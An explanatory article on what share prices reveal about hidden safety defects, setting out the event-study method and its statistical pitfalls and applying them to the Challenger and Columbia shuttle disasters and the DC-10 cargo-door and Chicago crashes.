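# How stock prices have reacted to hidden safety defects in technology

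## What a share price can reveal about a hidden defect

A hidden defect is a safety flaw in a product already in use that some people know about but most buyers and investors do not. The seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had such a flaw before the loss of Challenger in 1986. So did the painkiller Vioxx, which patients took for years before its maker withdrew it. When the company behind a product is publicly traded, its share price reflects what investors expect of its future each trading day. Economists have used these prices to study when investors learned of a danger and how seriously they took it.

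Knowledge of a defect usually comes in pieces. An engineer writes a memo, a clinical trial gives an odd result, an incident report reaches a regulator, or a newspaper runs a story. Each is a warning sign, meaning evidence that appears before anyone has established the defect. Economists call it price discovery when trading brings such evidence into a price. It is hard to tell from a price chart whether price discovery worked, partly for arithmetic reasons.

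### Why expected losses lower the price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If a product turns out to be dangerous, the company may lose customers, pay compensation and fines, and have to recall or redesign the product. Shareholders bear those costs, up to the full value of their shares.

The share price should fall well before anyone is certain that a defect exists. Investors who see a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion loss should value the company at about $2 billion less than they would without that risk, and should sell to anyone who offers more. Investors who own no shares can sell borrowed ones, known as selling short, and profit if the price falls. Both kinds of sale push the price down until it matches the new estimate of the company's value.

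A share price reflects only shareholders' losses, so harm to passengers, patients or neighbours affects it only as far as the company will have to pay for that harm. A product can therefore kill people and barely move the share price. Investors also demand a risk premium, an extra expected return, for risks that they cannot spread by holding many different shares. A flaw in one company's product is mostly a risk that they can spread, so multiplying the probability of a loss by its size gives a good enough estimate of the fall in price. The same calculation would underestimate the fall caused by a failure large enough to drag down the whole economy.

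### Which information the price should contain

Market efficiency is the claim that prices reflect available information. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gave the claim its standard form and sorted tests of it by the kind of information involved. In the weak form, prices reflect whatever investors could learn from past prices. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as annual reports and company announcements. The strong form adds private information held only by certain investors or insiders. Fama called full efficiency "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. He found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the strong one.

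For a hidden defect, much depends on who had the warning. If a memo never left the manufacturer's files, a share price that did not reflect it counts against the strong form only, which would surprise few economists. The economist John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, points out that prices usually react strongly when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it. If the warning was a trial result in a medical journal, a price that did not reflect it would count against the semi-strong form. Many real warnings fall between these two cases, such as an incident report in a public database that hardly anyone reads. Fama listed trading costs, information that is not freely available and disagreement about what the information means as possible sources of inefficiency. A later section covers the theories built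 on them.

Cochrane stresses that a market can be efficient in this sense and still crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash from the information available. A disaster can therefore surprise investors in an efficient market if the evidence available to them beforehand was weak.

Fama also noted that every test of whether a price reacted too little or too late depends on a model of what the share would have returned anyway. If the model is wrong, the market may look inefficient when it is not.

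### How an event study works

Researchers usually use an event study, which compares a share's return around a dated event with the return expected without the event. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out this statistical method, whose essentials have changed little since the late 1960s.

The researcher first sets the date of the event and the event window, the days over which the price reaction is measured. This window normally includes the day after the announcement, since companies often release news after the exchange has closed. The researcher then chooses an estimation window, a longer stretch of trading days before the event, to learn how the share normally moves. MacKinlay uses 250 days in his example. The two windows should not overlap, or the reaction to the event will distort the estimate of normal behaviour.

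Over the estimation window the researcher fits the market model:

R = a + b·Rm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return on a day when the index does not move. The slope b, known as beta, measures how strongly the share moves with the market. The remainder e is the part of the return that the index does not explain, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the share's ordinary daily noise.

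The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one that the model predicts:

AR = R − (a + b·Rm)

Suppose a is 0.02%, b is 1.2 and σ is 1.5%. On the day bad news comes out, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%. The model predicts a fall of 1.18%, so the abnormal return is −2.82%. The next day the market rises 0.5% and the share falls 0.38%. The model predicts a rise of 0.62%, so the abnormal return is −1.00%. The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the two, −3.82%.

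To judge whether chance could account for this, the researcher divides the CAR by the noise one would expect over a window of n days:

test statistic = CAR / (σ·√n)

In the example, the test statistic is −3.82 / (1.5 × 1.41), or about −1.8. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the statistic lies beyond ±1.96, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the event had no effect. The abnormal loss in the example is therefore not significant, even though it would come to $7.6 billion for a company worth $200 billion.

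The method is much stronger when researchers can average over many events, which is difficult with disasters because they tend to come one company at a time. MacKinlay took 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993 and sorted them by how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. On the day of bad news, the average abnormal return was only −0.68%, yet the test statistic was −6.93, because the noise of individual companies largely cancels out in an average. He also calculated that, with a true effect of 1% and noise of 2%, a test would detect the effect 8% of the time with one company, 61% of the time with 20 companies and 94% of the time with 50.

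### What a warning should cost

Let L be the amount the company's shareholders would lose if the defect proved real, and let p be the probability that investors give it. If the company would be worth V without the defect, its market value should be

V − p·L

The price thus already contains part of the loss. A warning that raises the probability from p₀ to p₁ should lower the company's value by the difference between the two states:

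cost of the warning = (p₁ − p₀)·L

When the failure removes all doubt, the probability goes from its current level p to 1, and the remaining loss arrives:

cost of confirmation = (1 − p)·L

In a hypothetical case, a company has a market value of $200 billion, a defect would cost it $20 billion, and investors think there is a 2% chance that the defect exists. A warning then raises their estimate to 10%. After that, an accident may confirm the defect, or an inquiry may clear the product.

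| State of knowledge | Probability | Company value | Change from the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 2% | $200.0 billion | – |
| After the warning | 10% | $198.4 billion | −$1.6 billion (−0.8%) |
| Then, if confirmed | 100% | $180.4 billion | −$18.0 billion (−9.1%) |
| Or, if cleared | 0% | $200.4 billion | +$2.0 billion (+1.0%) |

Investors in this example responded correctly to the warning, raising their estimate of the danger fivefold. The share price fell 0.8%, against daily noise of 1.5%. An abnormal fall at least that large happens on about three in ten ordinary days, and a standard test would detect the warning only about one time in twelve. Confirmation produces a fall six times the daily noise, which is easy to detect.

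The lack of a visible reaction therefore does not prove that investors ignored a warning. A large drop at the end does not by itself prove that the market was inefficient either, since the drop would be $18 billion even if investors had correctly priced the risk at 10%. Proving inefficiency requires showing that the evidence available to investors at the time justified a probability well above 10%.

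The same relation can be used in reverse, dividing a price change by the change in probability to estimate an event's full effect. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) does this for elections, using betting contracts for the probabilities. On election night in 2004, the chance of George W. Bush's re-election fell by about 30 percentage points on leaked exit polls while the S&P 500 fell about 0.7%, which implies a full effect of 2.3%. Later that night, his chance rose 65 points and the index rose 1.3%, which implies a similar effect of 2.0%. Without the betting data, combining nine plausible event windows with three plausible guesses at the prior probability gave 27 estimates, ranging from −7.5% to +12.8%.

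Hidden defects seldom have a betting contract that shows p, so p has to be guessed, and often L does too. If a company loses $18 billion in market value when a defect is confirmed, investors had put p at 10% if L is $20 billion, or at 28% if L is $25 billion. The formula also doesn't account for warnings changing estimates of L as well as p.

### Two separate questions

A market anticipated a failure if the share price moved by roughly (p₁ − p₀)·L in response to the early warnings. Its reaction once the failure is public is a separate matter, judged by how fast the price reached its new level and whether that level was about right. A market can anticipate poorly but react well, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to settle the other.

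Anticipation is the harder of the two to measure. If a warning has a clear date, researchers can examine the share price on that day. If suspicion spread over a year, the noise accumulates. Daily noise of 1.5% becomes about 24% over 250 trading days, so a single company's shares would need an abnormal fall of nearly half their value to be detectable. Averages over many events can show smaller drifts. In MacKinlay's data, companies about to report bad earnings had already lost an average of 0.86% in the 20 trading days before the announcement, which he interprets as investors gradually learning the news.

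However, a share price that drifts before an event may be moving with something omitted from the model of normal returns, not because traders anticipated the event. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) re-examined the well-known rise in share prices before companies join the S&P 500, which others had taken as a sign that traders were buying ahead of the news. The rise disappeared when the usual model was replaced with a synthetic control, a portfolio of other shares chosen to match the company's past returns.

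The speed of a share price's reaction to a failure is easier to establish than its accuracy, because the date is known and the movement is large. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2014, Justice Samuel Alito asked how well event studies could separate the effect of the facts from an irrational reaction to them, and counsel replied that they were very effective at it. The *Texas Law Review* article *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* rejects that answer, arguing that the method can show that a price change was highly unusual but not whether it was rational. Judging accuracy requires comparing the fall with an outside measure of the loss, such as the compensation the company eventually paid.

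### Where the statistics go wrong

The standard test is weakest for events involving one company and one date, which describes most famous disasters. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* tried the test on a broad set of US shares from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performed poorly, producing false alarms and missing real effects. The paper proposes comparing the event day with the share's own abnormal returns before the event, instead of assuming that noise follows a bell curve. With 250 earlier days, a fall would count as significant at the 5% level only if no more than about a dozen of them were as bad. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu go further and regard results for single companies as case studies.

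Adding more companies helps less when they all share an event date. A reactor accident affects every nuclear utility on the same morning, and their shares tend to move together anyway. If the abnormal returns of 50 companies have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the true uncertainty of their average is more than three times what a researcher would calculate by treating them as independent. MacKinlay recommends combining such companies into one portfolio and testing that, which accounts for the correlation but leaves a single observation again.

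A shared event date is an even bigger problem in a turbulent market. If the estimate of beta is off by 0.2 and the market moves 6% in a day, the estimated abnormal return is off by 1.2 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found this problem in a study of companies with ties to the incoming Treasury Secretary during the 2008 crisis. Those ties had seemed to be worth a good deal to shareholders, but the effect disappeared with synthetic controls. They conclude that the traditional method remains reliable for short windows and events that occur at random times, but that its errors build up over longer periods.

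Bad news also tends to make a share more volatile. The test estimates noise from the calm months before the event, so if the noise doubles when the news breaks, a statistic of −2.5 should be −1.25. With many events, researchers can instead estimate the noise from the spread of reactions across companies. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) found that losses after cyber incidents were no longer statistically significant overall once they allowed for the added volatility and for correlation between companies.

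The choice of benchmark can also distort the result. Many studies compare a company with an index of its industry, but a failure at one company often moves the shares of others, which is called spillover. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, which disclosed long delays to its new chip technology in July 2020. Shares in its rival AMD rose, lifting any industry index that included AMD, so Intel's loss looked larger against the index than it was. When rivals' shares fall too, the loss looks too small. If a crash or a meltdown makes investors doubt a whole industry, subtracting the industry's fall removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. One remedy is to leave the affected companies out of the index, but it is not always obvious which they are. For example, after the AI company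 Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares fell at the publishing and data companies Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer.

Other news on the same day is a more obvious problem. Snowberg and colleagues give the example of the 2006 US congressional elections. A study that stopped before Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned would have found that the change of control in the House of Representatives lowered the S&P 500 by over 2%, while one that continued past his resignation would have found a rise of more than 2%. They estimated that the change of control had no effect. The same difficulty can arise when a company announces a safety problem together with its quarterly results. Some statements also matter but don't move the price. If a manufacturer falsely assures investors that a product is safe, and they already believed it, the price doesn't change, although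 the truth would have lowered it.

The last problem is the choice of cases, because people remember the warnings that came before disasters and forget those that came to nothing. *Conditional Methods in Event Studies* (Prabhala, 1997) shows that when investors form correct expectations, the average surprise across events and non-events is zero, and that data on companies where the expected event did not happen make tests much stronger. Suppose there are ten companies like the invented one, and investors correctly give each a 10% chance of having a $20 billion defect. Nine turn out to be sound and gain $2 billion each as the doubt lifts, $18 billion in all. One has the defect and loses $18 billion. Investors priced all ten correctly, but a history of famous failures would include only the company that lost $18 billion.

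## The Challenger booster seals, 1986

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, fell about 12% that day. In June a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of the boosters. Maloney and Mulherin reconstructed the trading in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (2003) and concluded that investors had identified the responsible company within an hour. The case has become a standard illustration of how much information stock prices can reflect, although it involves only one company and one date.

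### What the engineers knew before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the flaw to a test in 1977, when pressure inside the booster opened the joint slightly, although Thiokol had expected it to close. The rubber therefore had to spring outwards quickly enough to follow the metal. NASA engineers objected to the design in 1978 and 1979, and in December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed.

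In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its seals at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then, and hot gas got past primary seals in both boosters. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber recovered its shape. It stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a memo on July 31, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and the company's managers overruled them. According to the Presidential Commission, the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about that advice.

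Investors could hardly have known what NASA's launch managers did not know. Almost all of this evidence was private, so the case tests only the strong form of market efficiency. The one partial exception came in October 1985, when Thiokol asked for help with its O-rings at a meeting of the Society of Automotive Engineers, where outsiders could have learned that the company had a problem.

Maloney and Mulherin looked for signs that anyone had traded on knowledge of the flaw. They found no unusual volume, price movement or short selling in Thiokol shares on the days of earlier shuttle launches. Nobody sold the shares short on the morning of January 28 before the launch, and the price was slightly up. They found no report in the financial press of an analyst expressing concern about the seals. Analysts at the brokerage Kidder Peabody were recommending the company the day before the accident.

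These results are consistent with no outsiders knowing about the defect, but also with a few investors knowing. The company was worth about $1.7 billion and lost about $200 million of that on the day of the disaster. Suppose a well-informed investor had put the chance of disaster at 2% per launch. The expected loss would have been $4 million, and each safe launch should have lifted the share price by about 0.2%. But the price normally moved by 1.9% a day, so even the average over the 24 earlier launches would have had noise of almost 0.4%, twice the effect. An engineer who sold short before every launch would have had an expected gain of only 0.2% each time, which trading costs could easily have consumed. The test can rule out a widespread belief that the next launch would probably fail, but it is little use for detecting smaller suspicions.

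### The day's trading

Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, and the Dow Jones news wire carried the story at 11:47. The shuttle programme had four major contractors. Rockwell International built the shuttle itself and its main engines, Martin Marietta built the external fuel tank, Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and Lockheed managed the work on the ground. Investors began to sell stock in all four companies.

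At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol because sellers far outnumbered buyers, though the share price had fallen only about 1%. Trading in the other three companies continued. Within half an hour of the explosion, Lockheed had fallen 5.1% from its earlier price, Rockwell 6.1% and Martin Marietta 8.5%. Thiokol next traded at 12:36, on Nasdaq, at 6% below its price before the explosion. The New York exchange reopened trading in it eight minutes later.

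The table shows how the four shares moved during the day, using prices and returns from Maloney and Mulherin. The first two columns of changes are measured from the 11:30 price, and the whole-day return is measured from the previous close. The test statistic compares the whole-day return with the average and variability of the share's daily returns over the preceding three months.

| Company | By 12:36 p.m. | By 1:00 p.m. | Whole day | Test statistic |
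|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.86% | −6.5 |
| Lockheed | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.14% | −1.6 |
| Martin Marietta | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.25% | −1.9 |
| Rockwell | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.48% | −1.4 |

By the close, Thiokol's stock had clearly diverged from those of the other three companies. About 1.74 million Thiokol shares had been traded, against a normal 100,000, while volume in the other three was roughly two to two and a half times its usual level. The other three had also recovered more than half of their initial losses.

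Whether investors had singled out Thiokol within an hour is less clear. When Thiokol resumed trading, Martin Marietta had fallen further, and at one o'clock the two companies' declines still differed by only a percentage point. The evidence that investors identified Thiokol early is therefore mainly the halt in its trading. Maloney and Mulherin argue that buyers came forward for the other three shares and not for Thiokol's because traders had already worked out which company was at fault. However, Thiokol's shares normally traded much less than the others, with less than a third of Lockheed's volume, and in the 13 minutes before the halt investors traded half a normal day's volume of them. A thinly traded share could run out of buyers first even if investors suspected all four companies equally.

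The early falls in the three innocent companies' shares look like mistakes, since the commission later found that no other part of the shuttle had contributed to the accident. Maloney and Mulherin argue that investors had good reason to worry about each company until they knew more. Lockheed and Martin Marietta made about 80% of their sales to government, compared with 40% at Thiokol, so blame might have hurt them even more. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that investors were still unsure at midday who was responsible.

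The statistics for the three companies also make the claim that they escaped look stronger than it is. Maloney and Mulherin compared each return with the share's own average and did not subtract the market's movement. The Dow Jones index rose 1.13% that day. If the three shares normally moved one-for-one with it, their abnormal returns were between −3.3% and −4.4%, and all three statistics pass the usual significance threshold of 1.96. In *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996) studied a wider group of NASA contractors and found a significant average abnormal loss on the day, confined to companies that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA. They also found that investors identified Thiokol "within days", though not within the hour, as the company most likely to suffer.

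### The search for informed traders

If some traders knew about the seals, they could have sold Thiokol shares or bought shares in the other three companies cheaply. Maloney and Mulherin looked for both kinds of trading and found little evidence of either.

No insider who had to report trades sold shares on the day of the accident. The closest reported sale was on February 24, when a divisional officer sold 5,000 shares. The engineers who knew most about the O-rings were too junior to have to report their trades, so the records don't show whether they sold. Between the crash and the trading halt, 52,500 Thiokol shares were traded in New York. If every seller had known the cause, they would have avoided a total of only $113,575 in losses.

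Buying shares in the three companies that were not at fault would have earned even less. Maloney and Mulherin simulated an investor who spent about $4.5 million buying every share traded in those companies from the shuttle crash until each price reached its low. Selling at the end of the day would have made a profit of $23,625, or 0.5%, which was less than the Dow's gain. The investor would have bought most of the shares while prices were still falling, at not much below the closing prices. Selling a month later would have brought gains of 12% to 22%, but the investor would have been exposed to other risks in the meantime.

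Maloney and Mulherin conclude that information entered the price without making anyone much money, but they could not find out how. Floor traders may have noticed who was selling, or phoned people who knew about rockets. Or perhaps no private information reached the exchange that day, and traders guessed from what everyone had seen on television.

### Whether the loss was the right size

Maloney and Mulherin also compared the $200 million fall in Thiokol's value with what the accident later cost the company:

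| Later cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlements with the astronauts' families | $7 million |
| Fees given up to NASA | $10 million |
| Profit forgone on $409 million of repair work done at cost | $40 million |
| Profit forgone by not bidding for a $1.5 billion contract for new boosters | $150 million |
| Total | $207 million |

The agreement is striking, but only the first two items, $17 million in all, are known payments. The others are estimates that assume a profit rate of 10%. Most of the repair work would not have existed without the accident, so doing it at cost may not have lost the company any profit. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), an audit for Congress, valued the redesign and recovery work at $505 million. It also found that Thiokol's maximum fee under its revised contract had risen from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the $10 million reduction.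 In return for that reduction, NASA agreed not to formally find the company liable.

The largest item in the tally assumes that Thiokol would have won the contract for new boosters and lost all of it by withdrawing. But the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Picked to Build New Space Shuttle Rocket Boosters* reported that the winning team included Morton Thiokol. The project ended in 1993. Thiokol also kept its existing business. SpaceRef's *NASA Extends Reusable Solid Rocket Motor Contracts with ATK Thiokol* describes a $2.4 billion contract for shuttle boosters running until 2007, the sixth in a series. Investors in 1986 could not have known any of this, and the $200 million may have been a sensible estimate at the time, but the tally is too imprecise to confirm it.

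The match also implies that investors were implausibly certain. If blame would cost $207 million and the shares lost $200 million on the first afternoon, investors must have been about 97% sure that Thiokol was responsible. The next morning's *New York Times* reported that no one had any ideas yet about the cause.

It makes more sense to split Thiokol's loss into the part due to blame and the part due to the suspended programme, which would hurt every contractor. The other three companies earned between 8.5% and 11.9% of their sales from NASA and lost between 2% and 3% of their value. Thiokol earned 18.2% of its sales from NASA, and Maloney and Mulherin calculate that it should have lost about 4.5% if investors had worried only about lost business. That is roughly $75 million, which leaves $125 million for blame. If the tally is taken at face value, investors put the probability of Thiokol's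 guilt at about 60%, and confirmation of its guilt should have lowered the share price by about another 5%. The price stayed near its new level for the next two months, but ordinary noise over two months is about 12%, which could easily hide a 5% fall.

### Blame or dependence on the shuttle

The whole argument now depends on the 4.5% figure. In *Crowds and market caps*, the economist John Quiggin suggested that Thiokol's shares fell furthest simply because it was a specialist. Grounding the shuttle would hurt a rocket maker much more than the large, diversified contractors. Quiggin had not yet read the study, and its calculation partly answers his objection. Thiokol depended on NASA only about twice as much as the other contractors did, but its shares fell more than four times as far.

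Profit figures support that answer. In March 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* put the company's annual profit at $119.5 million and the shuttle's share at about 20%, or $24 million. A two-year interruption would therefore have cost the company less than $50 million. Shareholders lost more than eight years' worth of shuttle profits, so they must have feared something worse than a delay. That fear may have been of competition rather than blame for the accident. Thiokol was the only supplier of shuttle boosters, but just days before the launch NASA had agreed to invite proposals for a second supplier, and any long interruption would have given competitors time to catch up.

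The blog Information Transfer Economics raises the more technical objection that a single shock could have produced all four falls if the shares were responding to the same force, with Thiokol responding about three times as strongly as Lockheed. This ratio is based on the three months before the accident, when Thiokol's shares gained an average of 0.21% a day, against 0.07% for Lockheed. But with daily noise of 1.86%, an average over about 63 trading days has an uncertainty of 0.23%, which is larger than Thiokol's average gain. Thiokol's shares were also hardly more volatile than Martin Marietta's or Rockwell's, which is hard to reconcile with a much stronger response to common news.

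Luck is harder to rule out. With four candidates, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, and the boosters were an obvious suspect. The public also did not have to wait until June to learn what investors had supposedly discovered in January. On February 3 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that NASA seemed to be narrowing its search to a booster. A week later, Aviation Week (1986) reported that NASA's interim review board blamed a joint in the right-hand booster. The share price reaction came about a week before the newspaper reports, and people could have inferred from it only which company was responsible, not that the seals were at fault.

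Economists would probably have written less about Challenger if Rockwell's stock had fallen the most. Only one other shuttle accident is available for comparison, but the studies of airline crashes discussed in the DC-10 case provide a larger sample.

### The same test after Columbia

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on Saturday, February 1, 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The boosters played no part. Lockheed Martin, formed from two of the 1986 contractors, had made the tank. Thiokol still made the boosters but now belonged to Alliant Techsystems.

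Before trading opened on Monday, analysts quoted in Investment Executive's *Shuttle's effect on economy may be small* (2003) expected heavy selling only in a company directly linked to a faulty part. Fox News' *Contractors in the Spotlight After NASA Shuttle Disaster* reported that investors already had such a link to consider, as early speculation centred on foam from Lockheed's tank. Yet Lockheed lost only 2.9% that day, while Alliant lost 11.7%. Boeing, which had taken over Rockwell's role, lost 1.5%.

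The booster maker's stock fell by almost exactly as much as in 1986, this time for an accident the company had not caused. The company also depended on the shuttle to nearly the same degree. The shuttle brought in about $380 million of Alliant's $2.1 billion in revenue, or 18%, according to KSL. Boeing earned about 4% of its revenue from NASA. Maloney and Mulherin used the other contractors to predict the effect of lost business, and using Boeing in the same way gives a predicted loss of about 7% for Alliant. The extra 5% would then have looked like evidence that Alliant was at fault.

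The two days differed in some ways. *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) attributes Alliant's fall to a downgrade by the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston, which was worried about the consequences of the accident. The shuttle was also ageing by then, and investors may have thought the programme was more likely to end. Even so, the comparison seriously weakens the popular version of the Challenger story, because it shows that the booster maker's shares can fall 12% without any suspicion of the boosters.

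Investors arguably did suspect Lockheed. The shuttle accounted for less than 3% of its revenue, so a 2.9% fall in its share price was large relative to its dependence on the programme, and larger in those terms than Alliant's. But a share can easily move that much on an ordinary day, and the result depends entirely on which company is used for comparison.

It is also unclear how much blame Lockheed's shareholders had reason to fear. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and described how NASA's managers had come to accept it as a maintenance problem. The board's chairman told reporters that the defects were inherent in the process and not due to human error (The Washington Times, 2003). Lockheed Martin (2003) acknowledged that some factors behind the accident related to the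 company. Investors may have suspected the tank from the first morning and still expected NASA to bear most of the cost.

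## The DC-10 and the question of who was to blame for a crash

The two shuttle disasters gave economists only a handful of companies to compare. Airliners crash more often, and investigators usually establish why, so researchers can average over dozens of crashes and check whether investors punished the company at fault. Early work on aircraft makers focused on the DC-10, a three-engined airliner that McDonnell Douglas introduced in 1971. A hidden defect in its cargo door caused a crash that killed 346 people, but most of the evidence about McDonnell Douglas's share price comes from a later crash with a different cause.

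### The cargo door

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against it and only the latches held it shut. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ground staff locked the door with a handle that slid pins into place and closed a small vent. If the latches had not fully engaged, the vent was meant to stay open and stop the aircraft from pressurising. But a hard enough pull on the handle could bend a rod in the mechanism and close the vent anyway, so the door looked locked when it was not. If the door blew out in flight, the cargo hold lost pressure while the cabin above stayed pressurised. The cabin floor then collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran beneath it.

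Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo hatch blew off during certification tests in 1970. On June 12, 1972, a door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the floor gave way. The crew landed the plane, and all 67 people on board survived. On July 6, the US accident investigators sent the FAA the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), which called for a door that nobody could close without engaging the locking pins, and for protection of the floor. The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that would have forced airlines to modify the door, but McDonnell Douglas persuaded the agency to let it issue service bulletins instead, which airlines were free to ignore.

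Fifteen days after the Windsor incident, Dan Applegate warned his supervisor in a memo. Applegate was an engineering director at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as expecting more doors to come open over the next 20 years, and expecting this to usually destroy the aircraft. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Convair's managers did not pass the warning on because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problem.

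On March 3, 1974, the door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and everyone on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the company had modified the door, but investigators found that a plate designed to prevent forced closing was missing. Three days after the crash, the FAA made the modifications compulsory. According to the NTSB, the earliest bulletin that the order enforced was dated May 30, 1972, two weeks before the Windsor accident.

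### Whether the share price moved in 1972

Nobody seems to have published McDonnell Douglas's abnormal return for June 1972 or March 1974. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a survey of the economic research on airline safety, cites case studies of the DC-10 only for crashes in 1979 and 1989. Without the earlier returns, the DC-10 case cannot show whether investors anticipated the Paris disaster.

The DC-10 case is a better test than Challenger in one respect, because some of the warnings were public. Applegate's memo and the FAA's unissued order were private, but any investor could have learned of the Windsor incident and the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB also published a full report in February 1973. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* said the aircraft and its maker had both enjoyed "high reputations" until the Paris crash, which suggests that the public warnings had done little damage.

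Daily share prices from 1972 would probably not settle the matter. If a disaster would have cost McDonnell Douglas 20% of its value, even a rise of ten percentage points in its probability should have lowered the shares by only 2%, which ordinary daily price movements could hide. Investors also had some reason to expect a smaller risk, because the manufacturer had a repair and the regulator had accepted it. The remaining danger was that no one would check that each aircraft had received it.

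### The Chicago crash and the grounding

On Friday, May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* explains that the engine tore through hydraulic lines as it went over the wing. The slats on the wing's front edge, which help it produce lift at low speed, then retracted, and the wing stalled. The crash, in which the cargo door played no part, killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

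Andrew Chalk examined the crash's effect on McDonnell Douglas in *Market Forces and Aircraft Safety: The Case of the DC-10* (1986). The crash happened on a Friday after the stock market had closed, and Monday was a holiday, so the first return runs from Friday's close to Tuesday's. Rose reports that the company lost about 10% of its market value, or $100 million, in the first four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate on June 6. That order grounded 138 aircraft at eight US airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year old lessons for Boeing*.

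Part of the loss disappeared as evidence emerged that poor maintenance had probably caused the crash. Chalk estimated net losses of 14% to 22%, depending on which day in July he ended the window, and found them statistically significant. When Gordon Karels tried to reproduce the results in 1989, his estimates ranged from a gain of 1% to a loss of 21%, and none were significant. The length of the window may explain much of the disagreement. If McDonnell Douglas's shares were about as volatile as Thiokol's, noise over the first four days would be about 4%, and a 10% fall would stand out clearly. By mid-July the noise would be about 11%, and only the largest of Chalk's estimates would reach the usual threshold for significance.

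The 1979 falls are therefore good evidence of a fast reaction, but weaker evidence of a lasting penalty. Chalk saw them as proof that market forces can make manufacturers invest in safety even when passengers know nothing about the technology. Rose replied that investors may have feared the FAA more than any loss of reputation, since the agency could order expensive changes to every DC-10 and stop sales until McDonnell Douglas had made them. The reaction of airline shares fits her explanation. Karels found that they did not fall significantly after the crash, but when the FAA grounded the aircraft, American's shares fell 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s fell 2.9%, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected.

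Investors were right to expect lost sales. Alitalia cancelled an order for six aircraft, and deliveries fell from 41 in 1980 to 11 in 1982. According to The Air Current, the company's president told shareholders that it had lost at least some orders because of the Chicago crash. It is hard to say how many, because two more DC-10s crashed in late 1979 and the US economy was in recession for much of the period. Passengers avoiding the plane do not seem to have been the reason. *After the Crash*, a 1983 study by Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso, compared market shares on 18 routes and found no detectable reluctance to fly on DC-10s less than a year after the accident.

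Ten years later, the shares hardly reacted to a similar suspicion. On July 19, 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system. McDonnell Douglas shares fell 0.9% the next day, when the market fell 0.7%, and rose over the following week. By then the company may have had few DC-10 sales left to lose. The shares had fallen nearly 7% on July 19 itself, but the crash came after trading had ended, and the fall was probably due to an unexpectedly large quarterly loss the company reported that day. A researcher who used the calendar date of the accident would have wrongly attributed that fall to the crash.

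### Pilot error and bad luck

The DC-10 alone cannot show whether investors distinguish companies that caused a crash from those that were merely involved in one, but larger samples can. For airlines in general, the average fall in share value is small. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman considered this very small compared with the accidents' total cost to society. Insurers paid for most of the direct damage, so the fall in share value mainly reflected expected future costs such as higher premiums and lost customers.

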